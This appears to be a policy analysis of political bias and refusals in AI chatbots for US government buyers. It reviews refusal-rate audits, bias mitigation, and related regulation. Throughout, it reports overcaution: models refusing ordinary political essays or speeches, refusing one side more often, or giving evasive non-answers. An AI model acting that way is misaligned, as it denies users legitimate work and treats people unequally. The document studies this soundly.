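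Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost 0% for Grok 4.

These refusal rates combine both sides, so they don't show whether a model refuses one side more often. If each side has the same number of requests, a model that declines 5% overall could have a gap of zero to 10 percentage points between the sides, since all the refusals might fall on one side. Llama 4's gap could be as high as 18 points. The worst gaps should lower the even-handedness score, because a pair with one full answer and one refusal would fail, but the score also falls when one essay is better argued than the other. Anthropic released the requests and grading instructions, so an agency could run the test and calculate the gap itself.

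Anthropic's training goals include a refusal rule that is worded even-handedly. One of the character traits it has trained into models since early 2024 is a refusal to generate rhetoric that could unduly alter political views or serve as propaganda, with no mention of a particular side. This trait is in tension with another of the company's aims, that Claude should make the best case for "most viewpoints" when asked, because a persuasive essay is rhetoric meant to change minds. A model that resolved the conflict by declining essays for every party would show no gap in refusals between them. A gap could arise if the model wrote essays for only "most viewpoints", since someone has to decide which ones don't qualify.

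Both companies use one of their own models to grade their models' answers. Anthropic checked whether this affected the results by using other graders as well. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Two competitors also scored slightly higher than Claude, which is some reassurance. But the graders disagreed about what counts as engaging with a request. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it, while Claude, as grader, failed those pairs. The graders differed most on Llama 4. Such an evasion is effectively a refusal, and an agency that doesn't decide in advance how to count it could get two different gaps from the same answers.

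System prompts can also appreciably change a model's even-handedness, as Anthropic acknowledged when it tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Research by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, described in Harrison (2025), found that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance that users trusted more. Customers who build on Claude directly don't have to follow Anthropic's even-handedness standards and can configure it to express their own views. An agency should therefore test the product as its staff will use it, including the agency's own instructions, because a published score for the model without those instructions is only a rough guide.

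Newer models have since replaced all six that Anthropic tested. Eleven days after publication, the company corrected Sonnet 4.5's score for acknowledging opposing views from 28% to 35%. Anthropic still includes political even-handedness in its 2026 system cards, the reports it issues with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, it says the model performs comparably to Opus 4.8 on bias and integrity. That is reassuring if Opus 4.8 was fair, but a buyer worried about unequal refusals would want the refusal rate for each side.

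### Audits by outsiders

There is much less outside evidence on unequal refusals than on political slant. Fox's testers gave each chatbot only a handful of prompts in early 2024, too few to estimate a refusal rate, and those models are no longer in use.

*Framing the Narrative*, which counted refusals to simulated conservative and liberal users, is better evidence, but its ratio of 1.6 for one Llama model means little without the underlying refusal rates. Refusing 16% of one side's requests and 10% of the other's gives a ratio of 1.6, but so does refusing 1.6% and 1%. The gap is 6 points in the first case and 0.6 points in the second, which few users would notice.

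That study also varied who was asking, while Anthropic varied what the user asked for. The two tests detect different kinds of unequal treatment. A model might write limericks about both parties for any user, yet refuse more often when a user mentions going to a gun show. An agency that serves the public has reason to test for both, since users will rarely ask a benefits chatbot for a limerick but will tell it a good deal about themselves.

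In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model gives different people the same facts. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request with 100 invented users whose age, sex, education, job and other details reflected the US population. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.91, and Grok 4 was the most consistent.

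As a control, Banyas and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times as the same invented user. Refusal audits should do the same, because models vary their answers anyway, and differences between users matter only where they exceed the differences a single user would see. The study itself is not a refusal audit, and a model that gave everybody the same refusal would look perfectly consistent on a similarity score alone.

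Wording can also change whether a model refuses. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports a test of seven chatbots on political quizzes. Most had guardrails meant to keep them out of politics, but the testers easily got around these guardrails, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. If a slight rephrasing turns a refusal into an answer, an auditor can accidentally create a gap in refusal rates by phrasing one side's requests a little more bluntly.

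### The Washington Post's test

In the most widely reported test of 2026, The Washington Post put about 30 researcher-designed questions on divisive issues to six models and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The test did not measure refusals. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on Christian values and conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments once.

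The Post's instructions to the models told them to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, got results close to the Post's under those instructions and then removed them. The share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell sharply:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
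|---|---|---|
| As the Post reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, leaving out fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, to which most Republicans would also say no. The exclusion is reasonable because agreeing with both parties isn't bias, but the replicator chose it, and it changed the result a lot.

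Some slant remained when the replicator had other models score the answers more strictly. 72.6% of GPT-5.5's responses still showed some preference for the left, though only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. For Opus 4.8, 29.5% of responses showed such a preference, and all of those took the right-leaning arguments seriously. So the Post exaggerated a real tendency, at least in GPT-5.5.

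One-sided answers are a separate problem from unequal refusals. A model that answers all 30 questions with left-leaning arguments has refused nothing, and it may write a good conservative speech on request. A model could also give balanced answers to every question but decline to write speeches for one party. Grok's results show how far the two measures can diverge. Grok 4 refused almost nothing in Anthropic's test, while its successor, Grok 4.3, gave one-sided left-leaning answers to two in five of the Post's questions.

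The distinction matters for safety training because a vendor can defend a refusal by pointing to the harm it prevents. If an answer on tariffs leaves out the case for them, the vendor cannot use that defence and would have to say that the evidence favours one side, or that 30 words left no room for the other. The Post's results may help an agency enforce a rule about default answers, such as the Department of Energy's, but they are poor evidence that refusing hate speech is ideological.

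### Where matched requests mislead

Swapping one word doesn't always produce an equivalent request. A leaflet claiming that Jews secretly control the banks repeats an accusation that people have used for centuries to justify attacks on Jews, while the same leaflet about Presbyterians is merely odd. If a model declines only the first, that doesn't show that it protects Jews and not Christians. A fairer comparison would be the old American claim that Catholics are plotting to hand the country to the Pope, which has also led to riots. A model that declines both conspiracy theories has a rule about a kind of accusation, but if it declines the one about Jews and writes the one about Catholics, the vendor needs to explain the difference.

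A vendor can explain away any gap by citing the groups' different histories. Jokes about women and jokes about men also have different histories, and a vendor who may use that explanation whenever its results look bad will never fail the test. The best protection is to make the vendor list the requests it considers equivalent before testing, and to have people with different politics check the list. Pairs that the checkers can't agree on should stay out of the headline figure, although an agency may still want to look at them separately.

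Paired tests can also mislead when the evidence supports only one side. If a model helps more readily with a request to argue that vaccines don't cause autism than with a request to argue that they do, it is following the truth-seeking principle. Paired tests work best where the two sides disagree about values or where the evidence is mixed.

A neutrally worded rule can also affect groups unequally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model declines 90% of requests containing false claims about how to vote, whichever party they help, and 1% of other political requests. If 10% of requests from one party's supporters contain such claims and 5% of requests from the other's do, the model will refuse 9.9% of the first group's requests and about 5.5% of the second's. A paired test would find no gap, but in everyday use the first party's supporters would be refused nearly twice as often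 and might reasonably suspect bias.

This evidence alone doesn't show that the rule is political, because the difference comes from what people ask for, not from how the model treats matching requests. That conclusion would change if the rule also led the model to refuse harmless requests. The LessWrong replication suggests how this could happen. Much of the bigotry that developers train models to avoid comes from the far right and often appears online beside ordinary conservative opinions, so a model may learn to avoid those opinions too. The replication did not test this explanation, but a paired test could. An agency would send matched requests that nobody considers hateful, such as requests for speeches for and against stricter border enforcement, and check whether the model refuses one side more often.

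A model can also have no gap and still be useless. It would treat all sides alike if it refused every political request, or if it answered each one only by saying that the issue is complex. The vendor in the limerick example could close its 6-point gap by declining 24 more limericks about Republicans, but this would not help any user. The agency should therefore check the refusal rate for each side as well as the gap.

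A test of equal treatment should also include requests that the model ought to decline. In its 2026 election tests, Anthropic combined 300 harmful requests, such as producing election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. A model that refused everything, or nothing, would get half of them wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. When given single requests, a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, declined nearly all the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, according to Anthropic. These results show that a model can follow a safety rule without refusing ordinary political work. Sorting the same requests by the party they favour would show whether the model applies the rule evenly across parties.

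### Whether the government should disclose its benchmarks

A vendor can run all these tests and still not know whether it will pass the government's. GSA's June draft let the government assess models with its own benchmarks and keep the data and methods to itself unless it took adverse action against the contractor. The Business Software Alliance (2026) objected in July that companies can't build a product to a specification they haven't seen. It pointed out that the draft set no limits on the frequency, scope or methods of the government's tests, and it expected different agencies to reach inconsistent results. It also thought charging contractors decommissioning costs based on such a test was unreasonable.

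The alliance asked GSA to use standard, publicly documented tests instead, with advance notice, limited frequency and protection for trade secrets. It noted that earlier OMB guidance directs agencies to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate. It also saw a contradiction in the draft, which required contractors to improve how they detect and mitigate bias but seemed, in its neutrality terms, to discourage filtering outputs. The final clause still lets the government use its own benchmarks.

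Industry has a strong case on the method. Stray (2025) says in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a clear, practical definition is urgently needed, and Anthropic concedes that no agreed definition of political bias exists. In the Post's test, instructions that never mentioned politics, together with a few fringe questions, accounted for the difference between 15.8% and 80% for the same model. An official using an undisclosed test could make similar choices, innocently or not, and the vendor could not detect them.

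The case for secrecy applies to the test questions themselves. If the government published its 400 pairs of limericks, a developer could train the model on exactly those requests until the gap disappeared, and the model might still treat limericks about governors or mayors unequally. This could also happen by accident, because published test questions end up on the web and then in training data. Security testers face the same problem. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist those attacks but fail against new ones.

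The two positions conflict less than they seem to. School examiners publish the syllabus and the marking scheme but not the questions. An agency could likewise publish its definition of a refusal, how it matches requests, the model settings, the number of requests and a few samples. It could keep the other requests secret and replace them regularly. A vendor accused of a breach should see the requests it failed, because otherwise it can't show that a pair was badly matched or that the grader mistook a caveat for a refusal. The June draft's exception for adverse action partly provided for this.

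The agency would also have to announce how large a gap it will tolerate. With 10,000 requests per side, a gap of one percentage point can be statistically significant, and hardly any model will treat two parties that equally. Neither the order nor M-26-04 gives a figure.

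## Bias as discrimination and bias as ideology

Discriminatory bias is worse treatment of people because of race, sex or another legally protected trait. Ideological bias is favour towards a political doctrine or party. A hiring model that scores the same application lower under a Black applicant's name shows the first kind, and a chatbot that writes campaign speeches for only one party shows the second. A paired-prompt test could catch both, but either can occur without the other. The hiring model may have learned the pattern from managers who weren't thinking about politics, and the chatbot may treat every race alike.

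Federal rules often group bias as discrimination with bias as ideology. Executive Order 14319 lists discrimination by race or sex under DEI, in the same sentence as critical race theory and intersectionality. Developers rarely intend a model to discriminate, so discriminatory bias rarely breaches a principle that covers only what they intentionally encode. But reducing that bias takes deliberate work, and because of this grouping an official could treat that work as a breach.

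One such safeguard is counterfactual data augmentation, which Dunivin and colleagues mention among the methods for reducing measured disparities. Developers copy training text and swap the words for groups, so that a sentence about a male engineer also appears with a female engineer. A hiring model trained this way should give the same application closer scores under a man's name and a woman's. If the vendor writes in its model card that it rebalanced its data by sex, that will sound much like the manipulation of sexual representation that Trump's order condemns.

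An official who objected to the safeguard would be wrong about the job applications but might be right about other answers from the same model. Nearly nine in ten American nurses are women. If a user asks for the figure and the model answers "half" because it was trained on equal numbers of sentences about male and female nurses, the safeguard has made the answer false.

Refusing to produce slurs is also different from avoiding discrimination. According to Dunivin and colleagues, human-feedback fine-tuning has reduced some harmful behaviour, such as toxic output, but left scores on tests of identity bias unchanged in prominent evaluations. A model that declines every ethnic joke may therefore still rank job applicants unfairly, so a vendor can't offer its refusals as proof that it doesn't discriminate.

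### The argument that mitigation distorts the truth

Mitigation means any change that a developer makes to reduce discriminatory bias. The general argument against it has three steps:

1. Without mitigation, a model's output reflects the facts.
2. Mitigation changes the output.
3. Mitigation therefore makes the output less true.

The conclusion follows only if step 1 is true of the output in question. If the original output was wrong, changing it could make it more or less accurate, and someone has to compare the new output with the facts to find out which.

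Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019) made that comparison in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial prediction algorithm, not a language model, that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme in which trained staff gave more attention to people with complex needs.

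The algorithm used insurance records, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015 with the patients' actual costs and health.

Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, so the algorithm treated both groups fairly as a forecast of spending, but not as a guide to illness. At the cutoff for automatic places, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care, so a forecast of their costs understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity in illness would raise Black patients' share of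 the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new formulas on the same kind of data to predict different targets. When the target was total cost, the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. When the target was the number of conditions, the top 3% accounted for 14.8%, and the Black share of that group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. A new score that combined predictions of cost and health reduced the disparity in that data by 84%.

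Mitigating the bias made this output more accurate, because the programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs. But the formula aimed at illness was worse at finding expensive patients. The top 3% of patients it ranked accounted for 12.1% of spending, compared with 16.5% for the formula aimed at cost, which already worked well for a hospital that only wanted to forecast its bills. Whether a change makes a score more accurate depends on what people decide the score should measure, and insurance records don't settle that.

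A defender of the three-step argument could reply that Obermeyer and colleagues corrected an error, which is not what critics mean by ideology. That is reasonable, but an official who accepts it has to give up the general argument. The official can no longer object to a change just because it was meant to narrow a racial gap, and has to show that the change made the answers worse.

### Where mitigation does reduce accuracy

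Tuning an image generator for variety sometimes makes its pictures less accurate. Google's generator, for example, was tuned to show a range of people and produced false pictures of America's Founding Fathers, who were white men. There is no correct race for an unnamed football player, so the same tuning could change the player's race without making the picture less accurate.

Reducing a gap between groups can also make predictions less accurate, even if the data are perfect. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 80 from group A and 60 from group B can do it. A flawless test passes exactly those people. Group B's pass rate is then 75% of group A's, below the 80% that federal guidelines on hiring have long treated as a warning sign of discrimination. To reach 80%, the employer must add errors to the results, either by passing four people from group B who can't do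 the job or by failing five from group A who can.

This is the best example for critics of mitigation, but the law does not always require equal results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, allows an employer to keep a test that produces unequal results if the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants could still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that worked as well and produced a smaller gap, though they would struggle to find one because the test in this example is flawless.

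Language models can err by relying on stereotypes or by overcorrecting for them. BBQ, a test of social bias that Dunivin and colleagues cite, asks questions about a scene first with too little information to answer and then with enough. A question might describe a Black man and a white man outside a shop and ask which of them stole something. With no further information, a model that names the Black man is prejudiced and wrong, so mitigation that teaches it to answer "unknown" improves its accuracy. If the next sentence reports that police found the stolen goods on the Black man, a model that still answers "unknown" has probably overgeneralized from that training.

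Critics could find another example in the same paper, although it argues that models should pay more attention to identity. Dunivin and colleagues improved GPT-4's accuracy in interpreting the identity of people who had reviewed their doctors online by prompting it to use its own model of how men and women express emotion. A model trained never to use such patterns would presumably lose that improvement. The three-step argument therefore describes a real risk, but an official can't use it to determine whether any particular safeguard has done damage.

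### The December 2025 order and Colorado's law

Trump applied the argument to state laws on 11 December 2025, the day OMB issued M-26-04. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complained that states were increasingly requiring companies to embed ideological bias in models. His example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

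Colorado's 2024 law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", but Trump's quotation leaves out "unlawful". Unequal results from an accurate hiring test would not have met the definition if the test was lawful under existing civil-rights law. Trump had a better point about one of the law's exemptions, which let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The exemption permitted some unequal treatment for a contested purpose, but it did not require companies to treat anyone unequally or to produce false results.

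No court will decide who was right about Colorado's AI Act, because it was replaced before it took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*, the government had never before done so in a challenge to a state AI law. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, lists what the legislature dropped, including the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for annual impact assessments.

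The new law mainly requires companies to be open about automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. From 1 January 2027, they must give notice when they use a covered system for such a decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer to correct personal data and have a person reconsider the case where commercially reasonable. The law has little to do with refusals. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the law excludes tools that give information in natural language if they aren't intended for these decisions and a usage policy prohibits that use.

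Colorado's attorney general can't yet enforce even this. The state adopted its final regulations in November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the federal court to block the law. Under a court order, the attorney general must wait until 14 days after the judge rules on that request to enforce the law, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

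Trump's December order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to models' truthful outputs. The commission missed that deadline by almost four months. On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, it published a draft called *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* and took comments until 31 July. After the comment period closed, PYMNTS reported in *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* that the commission had not finalised the proposal or said when it might. It does not appear to have done so since.

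The FTC reasons that AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, so customers expect the most accurate output the technology allows. A company that secretly steers the output towards another goal may therefore deceive them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the company's motive doesn't matter, and trying to comply with a state law would not excuse the deception. Ordinary mistakes by a model don't count as deception.

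A company can avoid the problem by telling customers what it has done. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* explains that the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect, and that one "buried in terms of service" may fail. This is stricter than M-26-04, which mainly requires a vendor to supply documents to the agency. A vendor that relied on a policy in the contract file could satisfy its federal customer and still have trouble with the FTC over the product it sells to the public.

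The proposal should matter little for hate-speech refusals, because a request for slurs seeks no facts and the user can see that the model has declined. The FTC's reasoning might apply better to the uncorrected hospital algorithm. If a hospital buys a score to find its sickest patients and the score predicts their bills instead, the hospital has not received what it expected, unless the seller made the difference clear.

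Kevin Moriarty argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the FTC's legal analysis is narrower than its rhetoric. On his reading, the FTC could act against false claims about a model but not against a model for expressing progressive views, and a company could sell a "woke" chatbot if it did not imply otherwise. The commission goes further only by treating the marketing of AI as an implied promise of neutrality. Moriarty points out that in an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the FTC declined to treat a company's mere silence as deceptive because doing so would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits".

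He also thinks the FTC makes no serious case that federal law overrides state laws, and the proposal's terms support him. If disclosure cures the deception, a company can obey both a state law and the FTC by telling its customers that it follows the state law. The proposal also describes Colorado's revised law as pushing companies to avoid outputs with unequal effects, but that description seems to fit the repealed law better.

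In comments to the FTC, civil-rights and consumer groups disputed the premise. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accused the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address discrimination makes a system less accurate. "Any" may be too strong, since the FTC objects to steering that customers don't know about. But the FTC does assume that avoiding unequal effects makes a model less accurate, and the hospital study is a clear counterexample.

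PYMNTS pointed out that the FTC has no test to separate a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. Models give different answers to the same question, so an investigator would need the developer's instructions and training records as well as the outputs.

### NIST's risk framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that many companies use to manage the risks of AI. The framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy systems, including that they are fair, "with their harmful biases managed". In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, DEI and climate change.

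NIST has not published a revised AI risk management framework. The 2023 text, including a warning that AI can worsen inequitable outcomes, is still online, with a notice that a new version is in progress. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure (*ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). They wrote that the framework gives everyone involved a common language and that companies have invested heavily in putting it into practice.

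NIST could carry out the White House's request without abandoning work on discrimination. It could delete the framework's main reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, which concerns the staff who manage AI risks, and keep the separate item under which organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST still seems to regard bias as a technical problem. When it dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in May, it included a task group on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Until NIST publishes the new text, vendors can't know whether the fairness and bias evaluations will remain.

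### The duties that remain

None of these documents repeals a civil-rights law. The Constitution forbids federal agencies to discriminate intentionally by race, Title VII covers them as employers, and the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars disability discrimination in the programmes they run. Vendors can face claims too. In 2024 a federal judge allowed a job applicant, Derek Mobley, to sue the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent of employers that used its screening tools.

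In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, a form of unintended discrimination in which a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another without adequate justification. But Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't remove it. Workers can still sue even if the government chooses not to.

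OMB has its own requirements. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), Vought set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must:

- test the system before use, in conditions that reflect the real world;
- write an impact assessment that covers the quality of the data and the effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
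- monitor the system for harm, including possible violations of civil-rights law;
- train its operators and keep people responsible for oversight;
- give people affected by a decision a way to have a human review it and to appeal where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any noncompliant high-impact system unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum is narrower than its Biden-era predecessor, which required agencies to look for and reduce unequal outcomes as such. But an agency can't easily assess effects on civil rights without checking how a system treats different groups.

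### Where a vendor can meet both demands

The conflict doesn't arise for most automated decision systems, because the neutrality mandate covers only language models. The hospital algorithm would have fallen under M-25-21 but not M-26-04. But if the Department of Veterans Affairs bought a language model to read patients' records and rank the patients for extra care, both memoranda would apply.

The vendor can satisfy both by having the model rank patients by how sick they are. It can check whether Black and white patients with the same rank are equally sick, change the stated race in copies of the same records to see whether the rank changes, and publish the model's accuracy before and after any correction. If race is medically relevant to a patient's case, a change in rank would need a medical explanation. A contracting officer who suspected ideological bias could then examine these figures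 rather than rely on the vendor's word.

Leaving race out of an algorithm is not enough to prevent racial bias. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, and they found its bias only because they had data on patients' race. A vendor that stops testing by race in order to look neutral will have no results by race to put in the agency's impact assessment.

Facts about groups should also cause little trouble. If an official asks the model for rates of diabetes by race, a truthful answer satisfies the truth-seeking principle and breaks no civil-rights law, because discrimination law mainly governs how the department treats patients. The same distinction between reporting a fact and acting on it helps when a prediction is accurate but basing a decision on it would be unlawful. The model can report that people who live far from an office tend to leave their jobs sooner,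 and the agency can decline to use distance in hiring if that criterion shuts out one racial group for no good reason.

If a customer wants each race to receive a fixed share of places however ill the patients are, a vendor can't meet that demand and also have the model report patients' needs accurately. The model would have to rank some sicker patients below healthier ones. Civil-rights law would rarely help the customer, because choosing patients by race to fill a quota is discrimination in most circumstances. The vendor should refuse the request whatever its politics.

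The harder conflict arises when an official treats every attempt to narrow a racial gap as DEI. M-25-21 calls for evidence that requires the vendor to measure such gaps, and if the vendor finds that the model underrates Black patients' illness, it has to deliberately correct this. The order's ban on racial discrimination supports the correction, but the official can still object because the order also bans ideological judgments without defining them. The vendor can show that the new ranking identifies sicker patients, but it can't make the official judge the correction by that result.

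## How developers can change safety behaviour and what else changes

Some vendors will decide that changing the product is easier than arguing with an official. Suppose an agency complains that a model writes every speech it requests in favour of looser border controls but declines one in ten of the speeches for tighter ones. The complaint is fair, and the vendor wants to fix the fault without ending up with a model that also writes abuse about immigrants. It has five places to make the change, listed here from the shallowest to the deepest:

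| What the vendor changes | Who gets the change | How the vendor can undo it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | One customer, if only that contract changes | Amend the contract again | Nothing in the model's answers |
| Content filter | One customer, if it has its own settings | Restore the old setting | Other text that the filter rates similarly |
| System prompt | Every user of one product | Restore the old wording | Answers on any subject |
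| Rater guidelines and reward model | Everyone who uses the new weights | Train again, or go back to the old weights | Answers to similar requests, and sometimes to unrelated ones |
| Pretraining data | Everyone who uses the model or anything built on it | Train a new model | What the model knows |

### What each change would do to the speeches

If the refusals come from the model's weights, a new usage policy would let the agency ask for speeches, but the model would not write any more of them.

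A filter is easy to adjust but imprecise. For example, a filter might rate text for hatefulness from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.5. If harsh but legitimate speeches about the border score between 0.4 and 0.7, and abuse of immigrants scores between 0.6 and 0.95, raising the cutoff to 0.7 lets through all the speeches but also the mildest abuse. The vendor could avoid this by giving the filter a better definition of hate speech. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of a family of models released that April, describes the company's Llama Guard filter as something customers can fit to policies they write for their own applications.

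A system prompt can address the fault directly, for instance by telling the model to write political speeches for any side, and the vendor can do this for the agency alone. But the instruction precedes every conversation, even those unrelated to speeches, and nobody can be sure in advance how it will affect them. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) calls system prompts a blunt tool for this reason.

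New rater guidelines would work more reliably if the refusals come from fine-tuning. The vendor could tell raters to mark down refusals to write an ordinary political speech, train a new reward model on their choices and fine-tune the language model again. Some developers train models on written principles, so they can skip collecting new human ratings. Ball and Hackemann point out that such principles are easier to edit than a set of human preferences. Either way, the new weights go to everyone who uses that version of the model. If the vendor has published the weights for download, it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

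Changing the pretraining data is the most expensive intervention and a poor way to fix this fault. Ball and Hackemann rate its effects as "fundamental", compared with "persistent" for fine-tuning and "superficial" for prompts and filters. A model can't reproduce information missing from its pretraining data unless someone supplies it later. A developer who removed all extremist text, for example, might get a model that was less able to write propaganda but also unable to explain extremist slogans to a government analyst. Changes to the available text can also affect other companies' models. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had shaped so much of the available text.

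A customer with its own copy of a model can change the weights without affecting other users. Will reported that more than 230 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An agency with such a model could have a contractor fine-tune its copy to write the speeches, and the public would notice no change. The agency would then also be responsible for any safeguard that the fine-tuning weakened.

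### Llama 4 and the 2025 Model Spec

Two of the largest developers had begun reducing political refusals before Trump signed the order in July 2025.

Meta reported on 5 April that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. It put the proportion of "unequal response refusals" at below 1% on a set of debated questions. It also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok. Meta attributed the historical left lean of language models to the text available on the internet, not to safety training.

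Meta didn't publish its questions or define an unequal refusal. Some of the improvement in balance may be arithmetic, since a model that hardly ever refuses has few chances to refuse one side more than the other. The low rate also depends on the questions, and Llama 4 declined 9% of requests in Anthropic's test that November, which included essays and jokes. The most important omission for the neutrality mandate is that Meta gave no figure for hate speech. The fall from 7% to 2% on debated topics doesn't show whether, or by how much, the model's refusals to write slurs changed.

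Critics thought Meta was moving the model to the right to please the administration. Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that it was "a pretty blatant ideological play". Axios also cited a 2023 study in which an earlier Llama had already given the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models compared. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, questioned why a company would advertise fewer refusals, since refusals help make a model usable by many people. That seems too protective of refusals in general, because a model that declines to explain both sides of a tax debate is worse for nearly everyone.

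GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ rights organisation, made a more specific complaint, that some of Llama 4's answers referred to conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change a person's sexual orientation. If the effort to present both sides of contentious issues caused this, then training for balance on values also affected answers about medicine, where the evidence is not balanced. GLAAD did not show this, and the references could have had another cause. Balance on such medical questions would not help a vendor meet the truth-seeking principle.

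OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), dated 12 February, announced revised rules for its models that embraced "intellectual freedom". Under these rules, the model should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda, and it may discuss any idea as long as it isn't causing significant harm. The rules still forbade detailed instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024, and attributed most of the gain to better training and some to the changed rules.

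On paper, OpenAI's revision loosened its treatment of contested topics but kept its rules against hate speech. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reproduces a list of rules that includes "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" and a ban on contributing to violent extremist agendas, along with rules to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

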